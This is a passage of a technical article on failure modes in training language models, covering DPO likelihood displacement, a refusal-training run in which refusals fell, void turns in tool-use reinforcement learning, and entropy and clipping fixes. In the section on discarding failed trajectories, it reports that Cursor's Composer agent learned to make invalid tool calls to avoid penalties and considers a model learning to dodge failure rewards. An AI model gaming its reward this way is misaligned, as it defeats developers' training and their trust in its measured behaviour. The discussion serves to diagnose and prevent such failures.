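| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No" and "Never", as well as other forms of "Sure" |

Training a model to say "No" instead of "Never" could make it say "Yes". A model turns the prompt into a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and scores each token by comparing the hidden state with that token's vector. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. When the two tokens mean nearly the same thing, the subtraction removes most of what their vectors share, including the part that represents disagreement.

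Imagine vectors with just two coordinates, one for agreement and one for mildness. "No" minus "Never" is then (0.2, 1), which is almost entirely mildness. Moving the hidden state one unit along this direction changes the scores as follows:

| Token | Agreement, mildness | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | (1, 0.5) | +0.7 |
| "No" | (−1, 0) | −0.2 |
| "Never" | (−1.2, −1) | −1.24 |

"No" has moved further ahead of "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has become more likely relative to both. Training also adjusts the token vectors in favour of "No", so the probability of "No" falls only if the change in the hidden state has the larger effect.

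For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity):

CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − S⁺ · S⁺

S⁺ is the sum of the model's hidden states across the positions of the preferred response, and S⁻ is the same sum for the rejected response. The dot means multiplying the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. A higher score means the responses are more similar. Computing the score takes one pass through the dataset and no training.

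To test the score, they used it to rank the pairs in a standard preference dataset, then trained on groups of 512 pairs taken from five points in the ranking. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and became more likely in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits between two responses, a measure suggested by earlier work, didn't predict the losses.

Training on many pairs may worsen displacement. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), an update on one pair also changes the probabilities of related responses in other pairs, so updates can interfere with each other. A stock reply becomes more likely across prompts in much the same way.

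### A model trained to refuse that began to comply

Razin and colleagues then used DPO to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt, and a judge model labelled them as refusals or not. A refusal was always preferred to a compliant response, and a reward model chose between responses with the same label. The models already refused most of these requests, so in more than 70% of pairs both responses were refusals.

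After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the training prompts, down from 74.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on test prompts.

This is the opposite of non-response, but it has the same cause as the blank replies in the three-response example. In that example, the loss fell as the gap between two refusals grew, while probability moved from both refusals to responses outside the pair.

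One of the experiments suggests that helpfulness training on pairs of similar answers does not always have the reverse effect of pushing a model towards refusals. Refusal rates fell even when the models trained only on pairs with two compliant responses. Razin and colleagues say that it is generally hard to describe which responses will gain probability. A developer therefore has to sample from the trained model to find out.

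They found that adding a likelihood term on the preferred responses prevented the fall in refusals, but that training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates more. These low-scoring pairs tended to contain one refusal and one compliant response, the comparison that the training was supposed to teach. Filtering worked when it kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusals fell again when it kept more. A developer who filters must therefore be able to discard at least 85% of the data, or collect better pairs. Training on a separate set of responses that people had labelled also avoided the problem.

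### DPO-Positive and related losses

Several newer losses are meant to support the preferred response directly. *TAB-PO* (2026) points out that DPO sets no lower limit on the probability of any token in that response, and adds a barrier for individual tokens. It is designed for structured output such as database records, where one wrong token can spoil the result.

DPO-Positive adds a penalty that applies only when the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that its purpose is to keep preferred responses likely when the two responses differ by only a few edits. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, give the formula. With Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ for the changes in log-probability of the preferred and rejected responses, it is:

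L = −ln σ(β · [Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ − λ · max(0, −Δ⁺)])

The next table applies this loss and the likelihood term to the earlier example, with λ = 5 and preferred responses of 20 tokens. Some training code sums the likelihood term over tokens and some averages it, so the table shows both.

| | DPO | DPO-Positive | DPO plus summed likelihood term | DPO plus averaged likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.69 | 0.79 |
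| Both responses become less likely | 0.22 | 1.04 | 3.02 | 0.36 |
| The preferred response becomes more likely | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1.42 | 0.28 |

DPO-Positive and the summed term both make the loss rise when the preferred response becomes less likely. With the averaged term, the loss still falls, so a weight of 0.2 can be strong or weak depending on whether the code sums or averages the term.

Im and colleagues proposed a different addition, called N-DPO, which penalises any change in the combined probability of the two responses, after adjusting for length. The preferred response can then gain what the rejected one loses, and less probability goes to other responses. If both responses in the example have 20 tokens, the penalty before weighting is 0.22 when both become less likely and 0.005 when the preferred response gains.

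*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence behind DPO with another measure of drift. The measure is built from a function of t, the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. To resist displacement, this function must have its minimum at t = 1 or higher. Otherwise the measure can favour making a response less likely. The paper proves this condition is necessary but not that it is sufficient. Its new loss reduced displacement in experiments run mainly on one model and one dataset.

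### What the repairs cost

Two comparisons from 2026 suggest that the older repairs can make a chat model worse. Im and colleagues trained three models on the same preference data and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares their replies with GPT-4's. The table shows win rates adjusted for reply length, with the change in average score on general knowledge and reasoning tests in brackets.

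| Training | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.8% | 18.2% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 21.7% (−3.3) | 23.7% (−2.8) | 9.0% (−1.6) |
| DPO plus likelihood term | 4.1% (+0.5) | 20.1% (+3.9) | 2.7% (−4.9) |
| DPO-Positive | 15.9% (+1.4) | 18.2% (+0.8) | 4.4% (+1.3) |
| N-DPO | 25.0% (+3.0) | 25.5% (−1.0) | 9.9% (+0.7) |

The likelihood term and DPO-Positive lowered the win rate in every case compared with plain DPO, but usually did better on the general tests. N-DPO improved on DPO in both win rate and the general tests for all three models, though Im and colleagues were testing their own method.

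Pang and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama-3-8B. Plain DPO reached a win rate of 9.4%, compared with 4.3% with a likelihood term and 4.5% with DPO-Positive. Filtering by CHES didn't help either, with win rates of 8.1% when it kept 90% of the pairs and 6.2% when it kept half.

Another of their experiments suggests a reason. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone lowered the win rate from 3.7% to 0.3%. The likelihood term trains the model to copy the preferred response, which may be a poor example even when it is better than the rejected one. Meta's preferred responses were probably better examples, because they came largely from recent versions of its own model and annotators edited some of them.

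Similar pairs may still be useful. Pang and colleagues applied DPO to pairs with clearly different quality ratings, then used supervised fine-tuning on the 7,387 pairs whose ratings were less than half a point apart. This raised the win rate to 14.4%. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes likelihood displacement as a critical issue but also keeps similar pairs, using them to compare possible updates instead of including them in the DPO loss.

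These comparisons measure the quality of chat replies, not how often a model ends them too early. A repair that lowers win rate by a few points could be worthwhile for a model that returns blank replies. The models are also small and date from 2023 and 2024, and none of the tests here include the much larger models of 2026.

### Choosing a repair

The most useful addition to a DPO log is the average log-probability of preferred responses on held-out pairs, plotted separately from that of rejected responses. If this average falls, it is worth reading samples, but the loss may not need to change. DPO often improves chat models even as the preferred responses become less likely, and Razin and colleagues think this displacement is often harmless in general instruction training.

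An average can also hide a large change in one token's probability. Im and colleagues found that most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in each response typically fell by about 10, making it roughly 22,000 times less likely. In a 300-token response, a fall of 10 in one token lowers the average log-probability by only about 0.03. Developers can catch this by logging the largest fall in each response and checking which token it affects.

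The probability of the end-of-sequence token needs to be measured separately. It should stay high at the end of a good response, where a fall is a warning sign of rambling, as in the therapy experiment. It should stay low in the first position and at the ends of earlier sentences, where a rise is a warning sign that responses will end too early. A developer can take both measurements on a few hundred fixed responses at every checkpoint.

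If either probability moves in the wrong direction, masking the end token in the DPO loss is the first fix to try, because it needs no new data and preserves the comparison between the two answers. The developer should also check whether the training code cuts off rejected responses at a length limit but leaves preferred ones whole. If it does, the end token appears only in the preferred response of each affected pair, and training on those pairs makes stopping more likely.

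The likelihood term makes sense when samples are getting worse and the preferred responses are good enough to copy. Once you have checked whether the code sums or averages the term, 0.2 is a reasonable starting weight. If the preferred responses are only the better of two weak responses, N-DPO is more promising, although it has less of a track record.

Filtering suits training for a specific behaviour, such as refusing or answering, where many pairs contain two responses of the same kind. Developers can often find those pairs with the refusal grader they already use. CHES is more precise, but computing it for a dataset of 60,000 pairs took Pang and colleagues about 50 minutes on eight H100 processors, compared with about 40 minutes for the training itself. For a model that refuses harmless requests, the most useful pairs to keep are those in which a full answer is preferred to a refusal.

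## Empty turns when models are trained to use tools

A model that uses tools works in turns. It writes reasoning and a tool call, then the software runs the tool and adds the output to the text. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. Researchers call the full record a trajectory. A void turn contains neither a complete tool call nor a final answer. It may be blank, break off partway through a program, or repeat the same phrase. In deployed models, formatting alone can cause blank turns after tool results, but training can also cause them.

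Each extra turn gives the model another chance to stop too early. If every turn had a 2% chance of being void, about 10% of five-turn trajectories and 18% of ten-turn trajectories would contain a void turn. The risk also seems to grow from one turn to the next.

### Why later turns go wrong

In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems by writing Python programs and reading the results. Training went smoothly with one turn, but with several turns the size of the updates repeatedly spiked and performance collapsed.

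One explanation for empty turns is that tool output looks unlike the text the model learned from in pre-training. Training code usually leaves this output out of the loss because the model didn't write it, but the model still has to continue from it. The model's predictions become less certain after unfamiliar text, so sampling picks improbable tokens more often. Those tokens become part of the context for the next turn, making that context even less familiar.

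One case study follows a trajectory through four turns. The early tool outputs contained tokens to which the model assigned extremely low probability. The model assigned high probability to its own text in the first turn, but stretches of improbable tokens appeared in the second and third. The fourth turn, which came after a void turn, was nonsense. In another example, a program for a geometry problem printed a fraction with a 16-digit numerator and denominator. The model later wrote a turn with no program and no answer, and its text broke down into strings of unrelated words. This model had already been trained with the repair, so the repair does not remove void turns completely.

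*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in models that answer questions with a search engine. On 50 training questions, the models' responses became less probable with each additional round of searching. This is consistent with tool output being the cause but doesn't prove it, because later turns also differ from earlier ones in other ways, such as length.

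This uncertainty can easily lead to a void turn, because a single end-of-sequence token sampled by chance ends the turn before the model has finished its program.

### How improbable tokens disrupt training

Void turns would matter less if they only wasted some attempts. Xue and colleagues show that the improbable tokens around them can also dominate the update. For one token c, the size of the gradient with respect to the model's token scores is:

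size = (1/N) · ρ · |A| · √(1 − 2P(c) + Σⱼ P(j)²)

N is the number of tokens the model wrote in the trajectory, and A is the advantage. P(j) is the current probability of token j, and ρ is the sampled token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The formula applies only when clipping, the usual limit on ρ, has not switched off the token's update.

The square root is larger for improbable tokens. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The square root is 0.14 if the likely token is sampled and 1.27, nine times as large, if the unlikely one is. But it never exceeds about 1.41, so it can keep gradients high without producing the spikes.

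The spikes come from ρ. Training code often makes several updates on the same batch, so probabilities change between sampling and updating. A probability of 0.5 can at most double, but a probability of 1 in 100,000 might rise to 1 in 1,000, which makes ρ 100. Clipping prevents the resulting large updates when the advantage is positive. When it is negative, the standard formula sets no upper limit on ρ, so the improbable tokens of a failed trajectory can get very large updates.

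Xue and colleagues also capped the norm of the total gradient at 1. Such a cap limits the damage from a spike, but it shrinks the whole update, including the part from good trajectories.

A void turn also penalises the good turns before it, because GRPO gives every token in a trajectory the same advantage. Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time in one turn. With several turns, it would solve the problem 60% of the time if none of them were void. If 40% of the multi-turn attempts contain a void turn and fail, only 36% succeed (0.6 × 0.6). Training then favours the single turn, even though using several turns works better when none of them is void.

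### Dropping trajectories with a void turn

*SimpleTIR* excludes from the update any trajectory that contains a void turn. In the example, the longer method then counts as 60% successful, so training favours it. This approach assumes that void turns will become rarer. Until they do, the model is learning a method that succeeds less often.

The approach worked in the experiments. The table gives scores on AIME24, a set of competition problems, and the easier MATH500. All the models started from Qwen2.5-7B.

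| Treatment in multi-turn training | AIME24 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20.8 | 73.1 |
| Leave out the least probable tokens | 23.3 | 72.8 |
| Leave out the tokens with the highest ρ | 26.3 | 75.0 |
| Stop at a void turn but keep the trajectory in the update | 26.1 | 77.3 |
| Drop every trajectory with a void turn | 50.5 | 88.4 |

A text-only model trained by reinforcement learning scored 22.1 on AIME24, so access to Python gave no benefit without the filter. The starting model scored 3.2 without tools and 1.7 with them.

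The scores for the alternatives are the best each run reached within 1,000 steps, so they overstate how well the runs that later collapsed did. Filtering individual tokens did not stop the gradient spikes. Stopping at the void turn prevented the nonsense that would have followed, but the score was still only 26.1, so penalising the earlier turns probably did much of the harm.

The filter stabilised training in these runs without a KL penalty, which is the standard safeguard, or a bonus for varied output. Other methods can also produce a good tool-using model. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with the filter scored 59.9 on AIME24, while ReTool, which begins with supervised examples of tool use and a more specialised starting model, reached 67.0. Xue and colleagues prefer to skip the supervised stage because it may narrow the range of methods the model discovers. They also warn that a void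 turn may be a poor warning sign in kinds of task they didn't study.

### Correct searches that become less likely

Deng and colleagues found that training updates often made their search agents' correct responses less likely, even though the updates rewarded those responses. DPO can cause the same likelihood displacement. The team trained base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 at 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and ordinary GRPO collapsed within 300 steps in all four models.

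The main reason is that right and wrong trajectories often begin the same way. Two attempts to answer who won Australia's 2015 rugby league final used almost the same search and found nearly the same passages. One answered "North Queensland Cowboys" and the other "North Queensland", which the exact-match scorer marked wrong. GRPO then penalised the second attempt's search along with its answer, although the search was good.

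If the searches were identical, the two pushes on them would cancel, because advantages in a group sum to zero. They don't cancel when the wrong attempts are less probable, since an update changes an improbable token more. Take a group of five with two right answers and three wrong ones. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, each right answer has an advantage of 0.6 and each wrong one −0.4. Suppose a search word has a probability of 0.9 in the right attempts and 0.2 in the wrong ones, whose phrasing is odder. A rough measure of the push is the advantage times one minus the probability:

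| Attempts | Calculation | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Two right | 2 × 0.6 × 0.1 | +0.12 |
| Three wrong | 3 × (−0.4) × 0.8 | −0.96 |

If the model represents the two contexts similarly, most of the downward push carries over to the good search. This can begin what Deng and colleagues call a death spiral, in which the model becomes less confident, its next batch contains more improbable text, and the downward pushes grow.

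In the run described in most detail, the likelihood of correct responses hardly changed at first, while reward rose. Between steps 60 and 120, the likelihood fell slowly, while reward kept rising and gradients stayed normal. After step 120, the likelihood dropped sharply, gradients exploded and reward collapsed.

One experiment applied a single GRPO update to checkpoints from training, for one question at a time, and reset the weights before the next question. At steps 120 to 140, the update made correct responses less likely for more than half of the questions. As the model learned to search well, the share of wrong responses that began with a correct search rose to about 60%, so a larger share of the penalties fell on good searches.

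This account has much in common with *SimpleTIR*, since both attribute the problem to improbable failed responses. Deng and colleagues object that the earlier explanation doesn't account for why PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second model to estimate the baseline, is more stable in the same setting. Their best evidence is that the decline began at least 60 steps before the gradients exploded, which suggests that the gradient spikes are a late stage of the problem.

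Developers can easily miss the early stages, because response length and the share of valid searches stayed almost constant. The most useful measurement is the log-probability of correct responses, separately for each turn.

### A penalty for falling likelihood

Deng and colleagues add a regulariser, called LLDS, that acts only when a response worth keeping becomes less likely. For each token k, they calculate the fall in log-probability since the model wrote it:

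Δₖ = ln π_old(yₖ) − ln π(yₖ)

π_old is the policy that generated the batch and π is the current one. The penalty is:

L_LLDS = (1/N) · Σ max(0, Δₖ)

The sum runs over the tokens of every turn whose total log-probability has fallen. N is the number of tokens in all protected responses, which are those with an advantage of zero or more. The full loss is L_GRPO + λ · L_LLDS.

Suppose a correct response has two turns of three tokens each:

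| Turn | Changes in log-probability | Total change | Counted in the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | +0.1, −0.5, +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Answer | +0.6, −0.3, +0.1 | +0.4 | 0 |

The answer as a whole became more likely, so the penalty does not count the one token that became less likely. L_LLDS is 0.5/6, or about 0.083, and with λ = 0.2 it adds 0.017 to the loss. On the 3-billion-parameter base model, a version that penalised every token that became less likely had an average score of 0.321, compared with 0.332 for this version.

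Unlike a KL penalty, LLDS lets the model become more confident in its good responses. Training already included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, which did not prevent the collapse.

In tests on the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, training collapsed near step 200 without the new penalty (λ = 0) and near step 220 with a weak one (λ = 0.01). With λ = 0.2, it had not collapsed by step 500, where the published curve ends. A weak penalty could look effective in a short pilot run because it delayed the collapse by about 20 steps.

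The next table gives average exact-match scores on seven question-answering tests. For the Qwen models, the GRPO scores come from the best pre-collapse checkpoint that the developers of Search-R1, an earlier system, had published.

| Model | GRPO | With LLDS | With LLDS and less protection for answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 0.312 | 0.360 | 0.440 |
| Qwen2.5-3B instruct | 0.336 | 0.441 | Not reported |
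| Qwen2.5-7B base | 0.350 | 0.480 | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 0.396 | 0.483 | Not reported |
| Llama 3.2 3B base | 0.212 | 0.374 | 0.427 |

LLDS has two limits that follow from its formula. At the first update on a batch, π and π_old are the same, so every Δₖ is zero and the penalty has no effect. The penalty can therefore have an effect only if the code makes at least two updates per batch, as it did here. It also protects any response that scores at least as well as its group's average, so if the reward favours empty turns or "I don't know", LLDS will help preserve those too.

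### Models that stop after one search

Stable training doesn't guarantee that an agent does enough work. With LLDS, the 3-billion-parameter base model no longer collapsed, but it still searched only once per question, even for questions that needed two pieces of information. LLDS protects the answer that follows the first search, which makes it harder for the model to learn to search again.

The variant in the last column of the table, LLDS-MA, reduces this protection by multiplying the penalty on answer tokens by a weight w:

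w = min(V/2, 1)

V is the average number of valid searches per question at that point in training. Answer tokens get half the normal protection when the model averages one search, and full protection when it averages two or more. The base model went from one search per question to more than two. Most of its gain came on questions that require several facts, where its average score rose from 0.240 to 0.372. Deng and colleagues use this variant only for models that have settled into searching only once per question.

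Another approach is to teach the model better tool-use habits before reinforcement learning. In *SynPlanResearch-R1*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) used a larger model to write example trajectories that followed random plans of three to eight tool calls. The larger model made 1.4 calls per question with an ordinary prompt, 2.05 with a plan, and 4.36 with a plan and a hint at the start of every turn, such as a suggestion to search again. The researchers then trained smaller models on the trajectories that reached the right answer.

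An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way averaged 0.580 on seven tests, versus 0.512 for one trained with Search-R1. Agents that started reinforcement learning without these examples also increased their tool use, but never searched as deeply. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what an agent already does sometimes, so for an agent that almost never makes a second search, good examples may be a better first step than changing the loss.

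### Control tokens that take over

A third study traces the fault to the control tokens that structure a conversation. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models on 300 tasks that required several tool calls. These models use one token to open a tool call, another to close it and a third to end the turn.

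Early in training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model kept tool calls and ordinary replies separate. Then stray tool markers began to appear in its ordinary replies. Eventually most of its output consisted of almost empty turns, containing only the marker that opens a tool call followed by the marker that ends the turn. The control tokens appear in trajectories of every kind, which probably helps a change in their probability spread from one task to all the others, as happens with a stock reply.

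The collapsed model could still use tools. Hao and colleagues tested it on a second benchmark, ACEBench, in two formats. In the format used in training, it scored 0%, down from 31.6% before training. In an unfamiliar format, it scored 24.75%, close to its original 26%. Changing the format works like a forced-answer test because it moves the model away from the tokens that had become too likely.

They then compared several ways of adding correct examples to the training. The table shows average scores, in per cent, on tasks like those in training.

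| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| GRPO alone | 0 | 1.5 |
| Supervised training alone | 16.75 | 20.0 |
| Supervised training, then GRPO | 17.25 | 0 |
| Correct trajectories mixed into the GRPO groups | 1.5 | 0 |
| GRPO interleaved with supervised steps | 20.0 | 23.25 |
| The same, plus written reflections | 25.75 | 19.5 |

When every attempt at a task has failed, the interleaved method trains the model on the correct solution, then returns to GRPO. The share of GRPO steps increases during training. The last method also trains the model on another model's written comments about what went right and wrong in each trajectory.

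Part of the benefit probably comes from which tasks get the extra training. If a model succeeds 3.5% of the time, about 75% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. When all the failures in a group score the same, the model learns nothing from that group through GRPO, but a supervised step still trains it on a complete, well-formed tool call. Supervised training before GRPO provides such examples only once, and its effect on the Qwen3 model did not last.

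The supervised examples account for most of the improvement. For both models, the basic interleaved method scored only 3.25 points more than supervised training alone, which could be partly chance. The method also made the 1.5-billion-parameter model more dependent on the training format. On ACEBench, that model scored 21.6% in the familiar format and 8.75% in the unfamiliar one, both below the untrained model. Adding reflections raised these scores to 25.8% and 12%, still below the untrained model. A developer who uses interleaving should probably write the supervised examples in several tool formats, though the experiments didn't test this.

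None of the three studies compares its fix with the other two, and they use different tasks. The symptoms give some guidance on which fix to try. The void-turn filter seems suited to nonsense after tool results, LLDS to a slow fall in the likelihood of correct responses, and supervised steps to misplaced control tokens.

### When it is safe to discard a failed trajectory

The filter in *SimpleTIR* looks like discarding invalid tool calls, a practice that taught Cursor's coding agent, Composer, to make such calls. A model can also cause a void turn, so it might seem able to avoid penalties the same way.

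A trajectory discarded for a void turn counts as having an advantage of zero. On hard tasks, this can make a void turn the better choice if the reward has no baseline or the baseline comes from other tasks, but not if GRPO calculates the baseline from the remaining attempts at the same task.

Zeng and colleagues use a different arrangement. About 10% to 15% of their agents' trajectories ran out of tokens or turns before giving an answer. They call these void trajectories, although the fault is running too long, not stopping too early. Such trajectories count towards the group's baseline but not towards the update. If they make up a share v of the group, the average advantage of the completed attempts, before any division by the standard deviation, is:

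v · (m − r_void)

Here m is the average reward of the completed attempts, and r_void is the reward recorded for a void trajectory. The next table assumes that 20% of trajectories are void and that 30% of the completed attempts succeed, earning 1 each:

| Reward for a wrong answer | Reward recorded for a void trajectory | Average advantage of completed attempts | What the update favours |
|---|---|---|---|
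| 0 | 0 | +0.06 | Completing the task |
| −1 | 0 | −0.08 | Void trajectories |
| −1 | −1 | +0.12 | Completing the task |

Discarding void trajectories lets a model avoid a low reward only in the second row, where their recorded reward is higher than the average for completed attempts. *SynPlanResearch-R1* assigns −0.2, the lowest possible reward, to an output with an invalid format and no good answer. If the baseline includes unfinished trajectories at that value, discarding them can't make stopping early better than finishing.

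Even when leaving void trajectories out of the update pushes the model away from them, the push is weak. If the model simply chooses between a void trajectory and a completed one, the push is v times as strong as with a full penalty, where v is the share of trajectories that are void. It is a fifth as strong when 20% are void and a hundredth as strong when 1% are. If the baseline is calculated only from completed attempts, there is no push at all, and void turns can become more common for other reasons, as overlong responses did in the Skywork experiments.

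A penalty corrects this but again harms good early turns. When Zeng and colleagues counted unfinished trajectories as failures, scores fell on all four groups of tests, by 0.013 to 0.042. The drop was much smaller than in *SimpleTIR*, perhaps because these agents had already learned from supervised examples and rarely started producing nonsense.

These studies penalise malformed tool calls. The software stops the trajectory as soon as a call breaks the required format, and the trajectory receives a reward of −0.2. *RetroAgent* likewise penalises episodes with no valid tool call. Malformed calls are well suited to a penalty because the software can identify the exact error and stop before any nonsense follows. However, the penalty also applies to the correct turns before the error. Penalising only the tokens of the faulty turn would avoid this, but a void turn often consists of the improbable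 tokens that cause gradient spikes, so this method, which none of these studies tests, would also need an upper limit on ρ when the advantage is negative.

A developer who discards void trajectories should plot their share of all trajectories during training, separately for easy and hard tasks. If the share falls, the filter is working. If it rises mainly on tasks that the model usually fails, the model may have learned, as Composer did, to avoid the penalty for failure by producing trajectories that will be discarded. The developer should then include those trajectories in the update, with a lower reward than a genuine failed attempt gets.

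## Entropy, length and data-mixing terms

The KL penalty discourages every kind of drift from the reference model. Other regularisers are narrower, and each preserves the variety of the outputs, controls their length, or keeps what the model learned from earlier data. None of them measures whether the model did what the user asked, so a term that prevents one kind of non-response can cause another.

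### How lost entropy leads to a stock reply

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, define it at one position as:

H = −Σ π(a) · ln π(a)

π(a) is the probability of token a, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If four tokens are equally likely, H is 1.39 nats. If one has a probability of 97% and three others have 1% each, H is 0.17. Training logs usually show the average over all positions in the sampled responses.

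Reinforcement learning needs some entropy because it compares different responses to the same prompt. *DAPO* reports that in training with ordinary GRPO, entropy fell quickly and the responses in some groups were nearly identical. Such groups produce no update, so a model that has settled on a refusal by then has no better response to learn from.

Low entropy may also make it harder for a model to judge when to abstain. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that GRPO made a mathematics model more confident in both its right and its wrong answers, and narrowed the confidence gap between them. The gap narrowed more in runs that lost more entropy. Since a weak confidence signal slowed recovery in the simulations by Che and colleagues, lost entropy could plausibly prolong a collapse, though nobody has tested this.

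As a model collapses into abstaining, the entropy of its choice between answering and abstaining can rise before it falls. The entropy is 0.37 nats when the model answers 88% of questions, 0.69 when it answers half of them, and 0.06 when it answers 1%. A developer waiting for entropy to fall could therefore see it rise during the first half of a collapse.

### Does accuracy cost entropy?

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy dropped sharply early in training unless something held it up. They fitted a formula relating it to test performance R:

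R = −a · e^H + b

With invented values of a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, a fall in entropy from 0.5 to 0.1 nats raises performance from 43.5% to 48.9%. A further fall to zero adds only one more percentage point. Cui and colleagues concluded that models gain performance by losing entropy, and that performance reaches a ceiling when entropy runs out.

Later experiments suggest that this trade isn't inevitable. When Jin and colleagues kept entropy near its starting level, accuracy on competition problems still rose and ended higher than in a run without this control. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, compared six training methods and found no stable relation between entropy and accuracy. One method drove entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model solved 71% of the MATH500 test problems.

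Yu and colleagues also found higher token entropy in failed responses than in successful ones, so preserving entropy everywhere can preserve mistakes. For non-response, the more useful measurements are the entropy at the first position, where a refusal or an empty turn begins, and the number of distinct responses per group.

### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus adds α · H to the training objective, where H is the model's entropy and α sets the bonus's strength. It discourages the model from becoming certain at any position. Jin and colleagues explain that choosing α is difficult because a large value makes entropy rise rapidly and a small one has no effect. They used an adaptive version that applies the bonus only when entropy is below a target. At each step, α grows by a fixed amount if entropy is below the target and shrinks by the same amount otherwise.

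An entropy bonus can also fail late in a run. In *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), the bonus kept entropy up until about step 1,500, when entropy spiked and training became unstable. According to the chapter titles of Verma's book, a search agent went through a similar sequence, with entropy collapsing in the first version and exploding in the next two.

The bonus is weakest when a model has almost stopped answering. If the model answers with probability p and otherwise abstains, the bonus pushes the log-odds of answering, v, by:

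−α · p(1 − p) · v

This is positive when v is negative, so it favours answering. But it contains the factor p(1 − p), and Che and colleagues prove that the push vanishes as p approaches zero. In their even mix of easy and hard questions, the reward's push against answering is 0.00015 when the model answers one question in 10,000. The bonus's push towards answering is only 0.0000018 at α = 0.002, a value that Jin and colleagues used.

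A larger α helps if the developer applies it before the collapse. But α would have to be about 0.67, more than 300 times as large, to keep the model answering 10% of that mix. A bonus that large would also apply to every token of every answer, including the digits in a calculation, where variety causes mistakes.

### Asymmetric clipping

Clipping limits how far a token's probability can move in one batch. The training code divides the token's current probability by its probability when the model generated it. Once this ratio exceeds 1 + ε_high for a token with a positive advantage, or drops below 1 − ε_low for one with a negative advantage, the token stops contributing to the update. ε_high and ε_low are both usually 0.2.

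The upper limit restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. A token with a probability of 1% can rise only to about 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. *DAPO* therefore raises ε_high to 0.28 but leaves ε_low at 0.2, since a looser lower limit would let training push rare tokens towards zero. The higher upper limit kept entropy from collapsing. Adding it to a run that already ignored overlong responses raised accuracy on competition problems from 36% to 38%, and the complete recipe reached 50%.

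Park and colleagues show that, for token probabilities like those of pre-trained models, the upper clipping limit lowers entropy and the lower one raises it. Even models trained on random rewards lost entropy, which Park and colleagues attribute to clipping. Jin and colleagues' results fit this account. Entropy rose with ε_high at 0.28, fell furthest with ε_low at 0.28, and fell less than usual with ε_low at 0.12.

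A higher clipping ceiling also lets the probability of a rare bad reply rise faster. Suppose an immediate end-of-sequence token has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and earns a positive advantage in every batch. It needs roughly 47 batches to reach 50% with ε_high at 0.2, and about 35 at 0.28. Raising the ceiling does not help the model learn an answer that is never sampled. *DAPO* draws 8,192 responses per batch, so if a model answers one prompt in a million, fewer than one batch in 100 contains an answer.

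### Restricting the tokens that remove most entropy

Cui and colleagues traced the loss of entropy to training that raises the scores of tokens that are already likely. Raising the scores of rare tokens increases entropy. For example, if a model abstains 90% of the time, raising the score of abstaining by 0.1 lowers the entropy of the choice between abstaining and answering by about 0.02 nats. Raising the score of answering by 0.1 increases it by about the same amount.

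A few tokens cause most of the drop in entropy, so Cui and colleagues restrict updates on only those tokens. Clip-Cov leaves some of them out of the update, while KL-Cov adds a penalty on KL(old policy || policy), where the old policy is the one that generated the batch. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) gives a setting that applies this penalty to just 0.02% of tokens. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics tests, as reported in *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the training library verl.

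| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with a higher upper limit | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

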